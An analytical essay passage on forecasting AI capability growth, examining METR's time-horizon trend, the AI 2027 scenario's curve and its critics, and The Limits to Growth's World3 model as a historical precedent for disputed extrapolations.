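Everyone in this dispute can accept that exponential growth eventually ends. Astral Codex Ten argues that it does not necessarily end when somebody happens to analyse it. The essay ranks the fit by Ge and colleagues first in a mock hall of fame for premature plateaus, ahead of forecasts that solar power would stop accelerating and that falling birth rates would stabilise. These cases show that forecasters can call a plateau too early, but they were chosen for that reason, so they don't show how often it happens.

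Predicting when a curve will level off, or at what height, requires knowledge of the process behind it. In an epidemic, for example, it helps to know how many people can still catch the disease. Similarly, Modis says S-curves should be used only when something able to multiply is competing for a limited resource. If no such resource has been identified, he accepts a good fit over a large section of the curve instead. For AI capability as a whole, neither side of the debate has identified a single resource of that kind, though chips, power and text might each limit part of the process.

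For anyone who refuses to model the causes, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. On one version of the rule, the chance that a trend t years old lasts at least s more years is

t/(t + s).

Counting from 2019, the trend in AI was seven years old when the essay appeared in May 2026. Under this distribution, it would then have an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two, though the essay says it is unclear whether the distribution makes sense for AI.

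The answer also depends on the starting date. If the trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it was only 20 months old, and its chance of ending within two years rises to about 55%. The rule also does not predict how a trend will end, since a change to faster growth counts as an end just as a plateau does.

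## How the choice of measure, period and cause changes a forecast

The starting date also changes how fast a trend appears to grow, and so the date at which it is projected to reach a given level. METR's time-horizon chart is a good case to study because METR has published the data and its own doubts about them, and many people rely on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to start the campaign to slow down AI development.

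### How METR builds the chart

METR's task set of January 2026 has 228 tasks, most of them in software. Several skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts the tasks, usually eight times each. METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as

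p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is the logistic function, h is the time horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. METR estimates h and β separately for each system. It then plots h against release date on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through the systems that led the field when they came out. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

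In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days for systems released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR counts a working month as 167 hours. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

| Systems used for the trend | Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
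|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | December 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

For 50% success, the choice of period moves the date by 13 months. The longer period has more data, but it includes systems such as GPT-2 that could only do tasks lasting seconds. The shortest period reflects current methods better, but it includes few systems, and its growth rate may reflect a temporary burst. Later data have not changed the estimates much. The writer Dror Poleg reports fitted doubling times of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

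The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older systems and higher ones for newer systems shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. With the old doubling time, the June 2027 date would be October 2027. The 196-day figure stayed the same, partly because METR kept the old estimates for systems released before 2023.

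### Requiring more than even odds

An employer might want an AI system to succeed more than half the time. METR's formula gives the length of task at which a system succeeds 80% of the time as h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6, that length is a little over an hour, about an eleventh of its 50% horizon. If both horizons grow at the same rate, requiring 80% success delays the one-month milestone by about three and a half doublings. That is ten months on the fastest trend and almost two years on the slowest.

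Even the 80% figure is uncertain. METR fitted other reasonable curves to the same results, and some of them doubled the 80% horizons of recent systems. But Jonas Moss argues in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If Moss is right, the dates in the last column should be later by more than three doubling times.

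Some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. Putting 98% into the formula gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about a minute, but the data can't support that estimate. One of the time-horizon study's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole set now contains. Almost all of those tasks would have to be free of errors, because if errors made 2% of them impossible, no system could score above 98%, and every system would seem to have a 99% horizon of zero.

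At its 50% time horizon, a system may be reliable on some tasks and hopeless on others of the same length, rather than having an even chance at each. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. This pattern is useful if people can tell the two kinds of task apart in advance.

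### METR's longest tasks

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the part of the task set where METR has the least evidence. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. It calculates that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, and METR suspects that this exaggerates the time horizons of the best systems. One correction lowers them by about 30%, though METR thinks the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

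The estimate also depends on a handful of tasks. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the system did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. Better results on easy tasks can also lower the estimate. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks the best-fitting curve was steeper.

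This uncertainty about the level has little effect on the forecast, since starting from 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours delays the one-month milestone by only two to five months. But a mistake about long tasks can also change the slope, because only recent systems can do them. Over two years, a doubling time of 89 days gives about eight doublings. If METR had overestimated the lengths of its long tasks enough to double the latest time horizon, the true number of doublings would be about seven, and the doubling time would be roughly 100 days.

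No task in the January set takes more than 30 hours, so a time horizon of one month is more than five times as long as anything METR had tested. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

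### Equal multiples and unequal progress

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They used the results of 26 systems on all 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, and compared that with the time the task takes people. METR's method assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve, and found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

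Within that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI. A system that can do 3-minute tasks is close to doing 30-minute ones, but it has to improve much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curve was also better than METR's approach at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. Accuracy improved most for systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period.

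This criticism weakens the individual time horizons more than the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes, and once rescaled, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published time horizons. METR's straight line seems to have averaged out the flat stretch, so its chart tracks ability well even where its minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the near-linear relation between task length and difficulty outside the flat stretch should continue for tasks longer than a day. If difficulty hardly rises between 30 hours and a month, a modest improvement in AI systems could push time horizons past a month, but if it rises steeply, time horizons could stall while the systems keep getting better.

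Changing the definition of the measure can have a far larger effect. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, defines an AI's time horizon as the task length at which AI and people succeed equally often. The figure in the title, for Claude Opus 4.5, is more than 800,000 years. It is so high mostly because METR's human testers, who had little incentive to succeed, often failed at long tasks. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method would give Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 35.9 minutes. Yet this change moves the estimated date at which AI reaches human level only from early to late 2026.

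The choice of measure can also mislead sceptics. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI research shows diminishing returns because annual gains on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Over the same period, by his figures, annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But no system can score more than 100% on MMLU. Under Ho and colleagues' formula for benchmark scores, a system whose capability rises by the same amount every year might score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% in successive years. Its annual gains would shrink from 23 points to 3 even though its capability was rising as fast as before.

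The share of errors removed is a fairer comparison. A rise of 16.1 points from 44% removes 29% of the errors, and a rise of 3.6 points from 88% removes 30%. Other evidence suggests that returns to spending may well have diminished, but the shrinking gains on MMLU don't show this. El Louadi also presents a smooth line of falling error as evidence that AI has not begun to accelerate its own progress. He calculated the line from the growth of training compute and the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, so it would have been smooth whatever AI systems had done.

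### Ten systems out of 32

A forecaster can also choose which systems to include. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, which projects systems 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, plots 32 systems from METR's data but fits its line to only the ten with "gpt" in their names. This leaves out every system from Anthropic, Google and xAI, as well as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which helped start the faster growth of 2024 and 2025. The ten include gpt-oss-120b, an open model that was not OpenAI's best at the time.

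Using the ten systems instead of all 32 makes little difference. The fitted doubling time is about seven months for the ten and 6.8 months for all 32, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months. The uncertainty within that interval has a larger effect on the paper's projection that AI in 2030 will be 200 times as capable as GPT-5, which came out 53 months before the start of that year. Over those 53 months, a doubling time of 7.8 months gives a factor of about 110, and 6.0 months gives about 460. The choice of period matters most, since a doubling time of four months, close to METR's estimate for systems since 2023, gives a factor of nearly 10,000.

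All these numbers depend on growth being exponential. Moss fitted four curves to METR's data, including an exponential, a faster-than-exponential curve and one that levels off, and found that all four fit the past data equally well. The 95% interval for the date at which time horizons reach 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with the exponential and July 2028 to March 2032 with the faster-than-exponential curve.

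### The curve behind AI 2027

The choice of curve had its greatest public effect in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could do the coding work of AI research much faster and more cheaply than people. None of the authors gave 2027 as their median forecast for superintelligence, but they thought it plausible.

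One version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes. It gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. As with r above 1 in the earlier model of research, the times add up to a finite total:

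4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon after t months is then 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), which goes to infinity at month 45.

| Months from the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 minutes | 70 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 20 | 1.8 hours | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 30 | 4.9 hours | 25 hours | 344 hours |
| 40 | 13 hours | 119 hours | 474,000 hours |
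| 45 | 22 hours | 256 hours | infinite |

The forecasters chose the faster curve partly because they thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also cited METR's faster trend since 2024 and the idea that a superhuman system should eventually manage tasks of any length. In his METR note, the time-horizon author agrees that this last idea supports a good argument for faster-than-exponential growth at some point. But none of these reasons implies a figure of 10%, and the model included no uncertainty about it.

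A computational physicist who examined the code objected mainly that the curve reaches infinity at month 45 whatever the starting level. It would therefore forecast superhuman coding by the end of the decade even if current AI systems could do only tasks lasting a nanosecond. The curve also makes other disagreements matter less. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, while another put it at ten years. If the time horizon doubled every 4.5 months, AI would reach those two levels about 28 months apart. On the faster curve, the gap is less than eight months.

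The model then added a further speed-up from AI helping with research and applied it to the exponential curve as well. When run backwards in time, the equation for this speed-up implied that AI had made progress more than 50% faster since 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had guessed 3 to 30%. The physicist also found a different three-parameter curve that fitted METR's data equally well but reached a time horizon of only a few months in 2030. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model.

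The forecasters replied that they preferred a second version of the model, which relied less on time horizons and added separate estimates of the time needed to get from good benchmark results to real coding work. This version still extended the time-horizon trend for part of the forecast, and nobody could check the added estimates against data. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, disagreed with the physicist about method but accepted several of the criticisms. He withdrew one argument for the faster curve, agreed that the graph did not represent the model, and added uncertainty to the 10% figure. His revised forecast, using his preferred version, put the median date for a superhuman coder at 2030.

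The forecast still depended on this one parameter after the revision. According to the METR note, changing how much easier or harder each doubling becomes can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050 in a later model by the same group. METR has little data on what the value should be.

Results so far do not show which curve fits better. Opus 4.6 came out ten months after AI 2027, with an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. The table gives 70 minutes for the 4.5-month exponential and 78 for the faster curve, a difference far too small for METR's tests to detect, while the seven-month trend gives only 40. AI 2027 looks too cautious on another measure. The blogger thezvi writes that the doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress, which METR reported in November 2026, came several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. But the forecast looks much too fast for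 work inside AI companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that between June and October 2026 the 80% time horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but benchmark charts lack this kind of evidence.

### What keeps a trend going

A fitted trend line continues unchanged even after the causes of the trend have stopped. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 largely to reinforcement learning, which developers began to expand from a small base. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on this method and increases that amount tenfold a year while its total compute stays fixed. After two years the method uses all the compute, and after that it can grow only as fast as the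 total. The post therefore predicted that time horizons would return to a slower pace of growth in 2026 or 2027.

If this explanation is right, the 89-day doubling time describes a transition, and forecasters should not extend it to 2030. But another source of progress may take over from reinforcement learning. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing part of the research, according to The Indian Express. A slowdown in the supply of compute would instead slow progress. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the slope up to late 2026 and disagree about 2028 because they expect different causes to dominate. Figures on how companies divide their compute might settle their disagreement, but more careful curve fitting would not.

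### From a time horizon to transformative AI

Transformative AI would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. To forecast its arrival from METR's chart, a forecaster has to assume that a system with a time horizon of a month, or a year, could take over most human work. In its note, METR calls speculation about such time horizons fraught. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work with others. None of the tasks in the set at that time involved repeated exchanges with a person, so it is unclear whether a system with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the feedback a human employee gets from a manager.

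Results also differ greatly between fields. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. When systems reach a one-month (167-hour) horizon on software tasks, their horizon on these visual tasks would be about two to four hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the visual horizon would take roughly another two years to reach a month. For making coffee in a real kitchen, the note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about two minutes.

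Even within software, benchmark tasks may be easier for AI than ordinary work. METR needs tasks that a computer can score, and developers can train their systems on such tasks. In METR's November evaluations, AI systems also tried work that requires more judgement. The systems designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but designing a test is much closer to choosing a research direction than fixing a program is.

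A longer time horizon may not save a proportional amount of labour. The METR note points out that a system with twice the time horizon might need human help half as often, but each failure could be more complicated and take longer to repair. To measure the saving, researchers would have to record how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking results and doing the rest themselves. A one-month time horizon in 2027 or 2028 would be good evidence that AI could do large pieces of software work, and perhaps that AI research would speed up, but it would not show that AI could run a hospital or build a power station.

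### The case for a simple trend

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart can still be the best forecast available. The METR note defends the slope of the long-run trend. Time horizons have risen so far, from seconds to hours, that even large errors in individual measurements have little effect on the overall rate of improvement. A plain exponential also has only two adjustable numbers, so a forecaster has little room to steer it towards a desired answer. The physicist who criticised AI 2027's model thought METR was right to fit only a simple curve to so few points, and later said that METR's exponential had held up well.

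The trend also reflects causes that nobody has identified. In late 2024 an expert on pre-training had good reasons to expect a slowdown, whereas extrapolating the seven-month trend required only the assumption that developers would find some way to continue, as they did with reasoning models. The METR employee's January 2026 forecasts looked too conservative within weeks, even though the employee had far more information than the trend line contains.

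METR's original extrapolation predicted that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2030. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 now gives early 2028, even with the slowest of METR's doubling times. The simple trend therefore gave a date about two years too late.

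## The Limits to Growth (1972) as a precedent

Anyone who predicts that growth will level off needs to explain what will stop it. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) offers one of the most detailed explanations. The team built a computer model of the world at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials. They concluded that if existing trends continued, growth in population and industry would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden decline. The book sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), and economists attacked it fiercely.

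### How World3 works

The model, World3, follows five main quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Its stocks behave like water in a tank:

new level = old level + time × (inflow − outflow).

The columnist who rewrote the program line by line for American Scientist counted about 150 equations in it. Only 12 describe levels, such as population, and 21 describe flows into or out of them, such as births and deaths. The rest carry information between parts of the model, for example from spending on health services to life expectancy. The modellers also had to supply more than 400 constants and starting values.

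Two reinforcing loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for further factories. Nordhaus (1992) notes in *Lethal Model 2* that models of this family assume a fixed ratio of capital to output, so they include no diminishing returns to capital itself. Balancing loops end the growth instead. A larger population has less food per person, so more people die. As mines run down, industry must use more of its capital to extract the same amount of metal and has less left to invest.

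These balancing loops could slow growth smoothly, as in a logistic curve, if they acted without delay, but the delays in World3 are long. Families take a generation or two to adjust to higher incomes by having fewer children, and pollutants do harm long after their release. In a related study, Meadows and a colleague calculated that if the world phased out the pesticide DDT between 1970 and 2000, the amount in fish would keep rising for more than ten years and return to its 1970 level only in 1995. A quantity that grows by 3% a year and stops growing 20 years after it passes its limit ends up 80% above that limit. It may also lower the limit by damaging whatever sets it, as deer do when they overgraze their range.

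Meadows and colleagues first ran the model assuming that people would keep behaving as they had for the previous century. This "standard run" included enough resources to last 250 years at 1970 rates of use. In the run, about 95% of the 1900 stock remains in 1970. Industry then grows so much that it uses up most of the rest, and mining takes increasing amounts of capital until too little remains to replace worn-out factories. Industry collapses in the twenty-first century, and so does farming, which depends on it for fertiliser and machinery. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls for lack of food and health care.

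More resources do not prevent the collapse in the model. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the initial stock of resources, industry grew for longer, but pollution then ended the growth. The same thing happened when they also assumed that recycling would cut the use of new resources per unit of output to a quarter of its previous level.

*The Limits to Growth* described its graphs as "not exact predictions" and deliberately left the numbers off the vertical scales. It compared the model to a thrown ball. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise and fall, but predicting where it will land takes far more information. Yet the book also said that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", and the press took up this second message. Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976) quotes Dennis Meadows as saying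 that "We are certainly going to stop growing." A claim about the shape of a curve over a hundred years is still a prediction, although nobody can check it quickly. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), a paper for the RAND research institute, concluded that the modellers generally overstated how well the model suited its purpose.

### The copper calculation

Before presenting World3, the book makes a much simpler calculation. If the world uses c tonnes of a metal a year and has reserves for s years at that rate, its reserves are cs tonnes. If use grows at a rate r, the total used after T years is c(e^(rT) − 1)/r. Setting this equal to cs gives the year in which the reserves run out:

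T = ln(rs + 1)/r.

Copper had known reserves of 308 million tonnes, enough for 36 years at constant use, and the projected growth in use was 4.6% a year. So

T = ln(0.046 × 36 + 1)/0.046 ≈ 21 years.

With five times the reserves, T is 48 years, so both of the book's figures are correct. The table extends the calculation to larger reserves.

| Reserves compared with 1970 | Years at constant use | Years at 4.6% growth |
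|---|---|---|
| Same | 36 | 21 |
| 5 times | 180 | 48 |
| 25 times | 900 | 81 |
| 125 times | 4,500 | 116 |

When consumption grows exponentially and reserves are already large, each further fivefold increase in reserves adds only about 35 years to how long they last. This explains why doubling the resources in World3 made so little difference.

Counting from 1970, copper should have run out in 1991, or in 2018 with five times the reserves. Neither happened, because use grew more slowly than assumed and reserves increased. For five times the reserves to run out in 2018, annual use would have had to reach almost 80 million tonnes, but mines produced about 20 million tonnes that year. Even at 2% growth, the 1970 reserves would have run out in 1997, so mining continued mainly because reserves grew. A reserve is the amount of metal that miners know about and can extract at a profit, so exploration,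 better methods and higher prices all increase it. By 2018 mines had extracted far more than the 308 million tonnes of reserves known in 1970, and known reserves had still more than doubled.

Copper mining also came to need less labour per tonne. In figures that Nordhaus collected for the United States, output per hour in copper mining fell by 0.3% a year from 1965 to 1973, then rose by 6% a year until 1989, when it was about two and a half times its 1973 level. In oil and gas, output per hour fell by 3.5% a year over the same 16 years. Depletion was therefore a real constraint, which technology overcame in copper mining but not in oil and gas.

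Meadows and colleagues warned that actual availability would depend on ore grades, mining technology, prices and substitutes, which the index leaves out. Their more detailed model of chromium gave a lifetime of 125 years, compared with 95 from the index. Critics still often treat the copper figures as failed forecasts. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*, for example, lists copper's 36 years among the book's depletion dates. Meadows and colleagues did, however, conclude that most important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially, whatever the assumptions about discoveries and technology. That claim does not depend on the 1970 reserves, and the date it refers to is still decades away.

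### Guesses, data and the missing progress

Nordhaus had first attacked this kind of modelling in 1973, when he criticized World2, the model by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester from which Meadows and colleagues developed World3. Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), by the chemist Ugo Bardi, quotes his main charge: "Not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies." As an example, Nordhaus plotted birth rates against income in several countries and showed that Forrester's curve did not fit them.

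Forrester replied that Nordhaus had taken one equation and held every other influence on births constant, whereas in real countries other conditions change along with income. When Forrester ran the whole model, its birth rates were broadly consistent with the historical data. Bardi, who defends the book, adds that both teams chose their constants so that the models roughly reproduced the past. Forrester's reply refutes Nordhaus's example, but a model with hundreds of adjustable numbers can easily be made to reproduce the past.

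A University of Sussex research group examined the data more closely in *Models of Doom* (1973), a reply to *The Limits to Growth*. According to eoinaldo's *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, Sam Cole of the group found that the only real data in Forrester's model seemed to be the world's population in 1900 and 1970. World3 had three times as many equations but no better data. Its assumptions about how a single country would change often came from comparing rich and poor countries at one time.

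Where data were missing, Meadows and colleagues guessed and tested the guess. For example, they knew very little about how global pollution affects life expectancy, so they drew several possible curves and ran the model with each. The overall pattern hardly changed, so they kept the curve they found most plausible, in which ten times as much pollution has almost no effect and a hundred times as much has a large effect. This is a sensible way to check a single number, but it can't reveal the effect of an equation that the model lacks.

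The Limits to Growth tested new technologies in its World3 model only as one-time improvements, so the model lacked continuing technological progress. If recycling cuts the new metal used per product to a quarter, but industry grows by 4% a year, output quadruples in about 35 years and total metal use returns to its starting level. If use per product instead fell by about 4% every year, total use would never rise. Larger one-time improvements only delay the collapse, so testing them doesn't show what steady improvement would do.

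Nordhaus showed how much this matters with a small model of his own. With typical values for the contributions of labour, capital, land and resources to output,

growth of income per person = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ)/0.8,

where h is the yearly rate of technological progress, n is population growth and μ is the share of the remaining resources that the world uses each year. He set n at 1% and μ at 0.5%.

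| Technological progress per year | Growth of income per person | Income after a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.31% | 73% of the starting level |
| 0.25% | 0 | unchanged |
| 1% | 0.94% | 2.6 times |
| 2% | 2.2% | 8.9 times |

Progress of more than 0.25% a year turns decline into endless growth, and developed countries had historically managed 1 to 2%. The conclusion holds even with much faster depletion. In 1970 the world was using one thirty-sixth of its known copper reserves a year. If it used up that share of its remaining resources every year, the threshold would rise only to about 0.48%.

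The model assumes that other inputs can replace resources fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. As with compute and research labour, a value below 1 would make the scarce input a bottleneck. If technology also did not improve, output would eventually shrink as fast as the supply of resources. Nordhaus therefore called the dispute empirical, and wrote that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed that the pessimistic scenario was impossible.

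According to eoinaldo, the Sussex group also found that starting the model in 1850 instead of 1900 produced a collapse by 1970. Anyone who defends the model by saying that its constants describe the twentieth century and do not apply to 1850 would also have to explain why they apply to 2050, when technology and behaviour may have changed just as much.

### Simon's wager

Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate*, written four years after the book appeared, says that the book, among other faults, neglects prices as a means of allocating scarce resources. The economist Julian Simon based his case on prices. When a metal becomes scarce its price rises, so miners look for more of it, manufacturers use less, and inventors look for substitutes. Telephone companies, for instance, replaced many copper cables with glass fibre. *Prosperity with growth* (2015) reports that Simon thought the word "finite"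 was inappropriate for natural resources and even "downright misleading". He meant that people want the services a resource provides, such as carrying a signal, and can find other ways to supply them.

In 1980 Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had warned of overpopulation, that five metals would become cheaper over the next ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price rose, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price fell. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576, because the adjusted price had fallen from $1,000 to about $424.

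Simon won partly because the bet began after a decade of high inflation and rising raw material prices. He also benefited from a long-term trend, as commodity prices fell over the twentieth century as a whole. *Prosperity with growth* says this trend appeared to support his view until about a decade before its publication. Prices then rose steeply as China industrialised, and Ehrlich would probably have won a bet on the same five metals from 2000 to 2010. A single ten-year bet was therefore weak evidence for either man's view. The growth of copper reserves, which continued through periods of both high and low prices, better supports Simon's explanation of why resources become more available.

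### Agreement before the turning point

Later comparisons have partly restored the book's reputation. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, Turner (2008) checked the book's scenarios against data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the data compared favourably with the standard run. He also corrected the widespread belief that the book had predicted collapse before 2000. Smithsonian Magazine's *Looking Back on the Limits of Growth* reported his result as support for the conclusion that the world is "on track for disaster".

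The data do not support that much, because they end long before the standard run collapses, around the middle of the twenty-first century. Foresight Institute's *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism* objects that population in the years they cover followed the existing growth trend. Someone who expected growth to continue forever would have made nearly the same forecast for 2000. For the same reason, the early part of an S-curve is useless for estimating its ceiling.

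Suppose a reader in 1970 thought a collapse was 20% likely. If the next thirty years of data were equally probable with or without a later collapse, the reader's estimate in 2000 should still be 20%. Even if the data were one and a half times as probable with a later collapse as without one, the estimate would rise only to 27%.

Turner repeated the comparison in 2014 with a similar result. In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios from a later version of the model. The best fit had moved from the original standard run to two other scenarios, one with doubled resources and one with rapid technological progress. Growth soon stops in both, but only the doubled-resources scenario ends in collapse, so the data cannot show whether to expect one.

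Arjuna Nebel and colleagues recalibrated the World3 model in 2023 and again got overshoot and collapse. eoinaldo says the model's most recent update also gives this result. Recalibration changes the model's constants but keeps most of its structure, so it is not independent evidence that the structure is right.

The 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, provides a stronger test because its turning points came sooner. In the baseline scenario that Nordhaus describes, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades, while industrial production per person peaks around 2010. Both were higher in the early 2020s than at their supposed peaks. This counts against the scenario's timing, and against its account of food in particular, though a later decline remains possible. Jackson (2016), writing for a group of British parliamentarians, argued that if the Club of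 Rome was right, the next few decades would be decisive. If defenders keep moving the decisive period later, they may still turn out to be right, but the years already past are not evidence for their view.

The book's forecast for atmospheric carbon dioxide was more accurate. It predicted 380 parts per million by 2000, and the recorded figure was 370, as eoinaldo points out. The level in 1970 was about 325, so the forecast overstated the rise by roughly a fifth. It was a simple thirty-year extrapolation, separate from the World3 runs, so its accuracy is little evidence for the predicted collapse. It does suggest that the critics who concentrated on running out of metals paid too little attention to pollution.

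### World3 and forecasts of AI

People can use *The Limits to Growth* for two opposite arguments about AI. Someone who doubts an intelligence explosion can compare forecasts of one to World3, presenting it as an alarming computer model that turned guesses into a forecast of catastrophe. Someone who expects an explosion can compare the doubters' arguments to the book, presenting it as a forecast of limits that underrated innovation. In *Economic Growth and Its Critics*, Lomborg draws a lesson of the second kind for the world economy, that the decades since 1972 have shown a need for more growth.

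| Feature | World3 | Forecasts of an AI explosion | Forecasts that AI will level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | End growth | Speed growth up | Weaken as ideas get harder to find |
| Continuing innovation | Left out | Speeds itself up | Too slow, or needs a new breakthrough |
| Important numbers | Many guesses | Some measured, some guessed | Some measured, many never stated |
| Size of the model | Over 400 constants | From two numbers upwards | Often three numbers, or no model |
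| A physical stock that runs down | Yes | No | Only in part, as with text for training |
| Time until events test it | Decades | Months to years | Months to years |

World3 most closely resembles alarming AI forecasts where the equations guarantee the outcome. A preprint, *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), argues that the design of World3's scenarios makes every growth-based path end in collapse. The faster curve behind AI 2027 has the same weakness, and its key number was a guess, as was the effect of pollution on life expectancy in World3. In both cases, the calculation shows what follows from an assumption but provides no evidence for that assumption.

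Most of the argument for an explosion depends on whether r is above 1, rather than on a large model. Nordhaus's threshold for technological progress plays a similar role in the older dispute. Historical progress was four to eight times as fast as that threshold, so even large errors would not have reversed his answer. Estimates of r for AI lie on both sides of 1, so neither side in the AI dispute has evidence nearly as firm as economists had against World3.

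The second argument, that sceptics underrate innovation, fits some of the recent history well. A method such as pre-training is like a known reserve, because people can estimate how soon it will run out but not what they will find next. Those who expected progress to end in late 2024 repeated the mistake of the copper index by treating the methods then in use as the whole supply. They did not allow for a new discovery, which turned out to be reasoning models.

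The comparison doesn't apply to the better arguments for levelling off. Thorstad's argument, like the measurements by Bloom and colleagues, concerns how much research each innovation takes. If each one takes more than the last, the fact that innovation has overcome other limits doesn't answer the argument. Copper is also not a precedent for an explosion, because productivity in copper mines grew at a fairly ordinary exponential rate, and cheaper copper did not multiply the number of people inventing better ways to mine it. The failure of the copper forecast makes continued growth more plausible, but not acceleration.

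In World3, delays can also cause overshoot, which an S-curve omits. The same could happen with AI compute. Data centres take years to build, and investors pay for them before they know what revenue the finished systems will earn. If revenue disappoints, companies may find that they have built too much, and the growth of compute could fall sharply instead of levelling off. Unlike the ore in a depleted mine, though, the chips and methods would still exist, so progress could resume once investment recovered.

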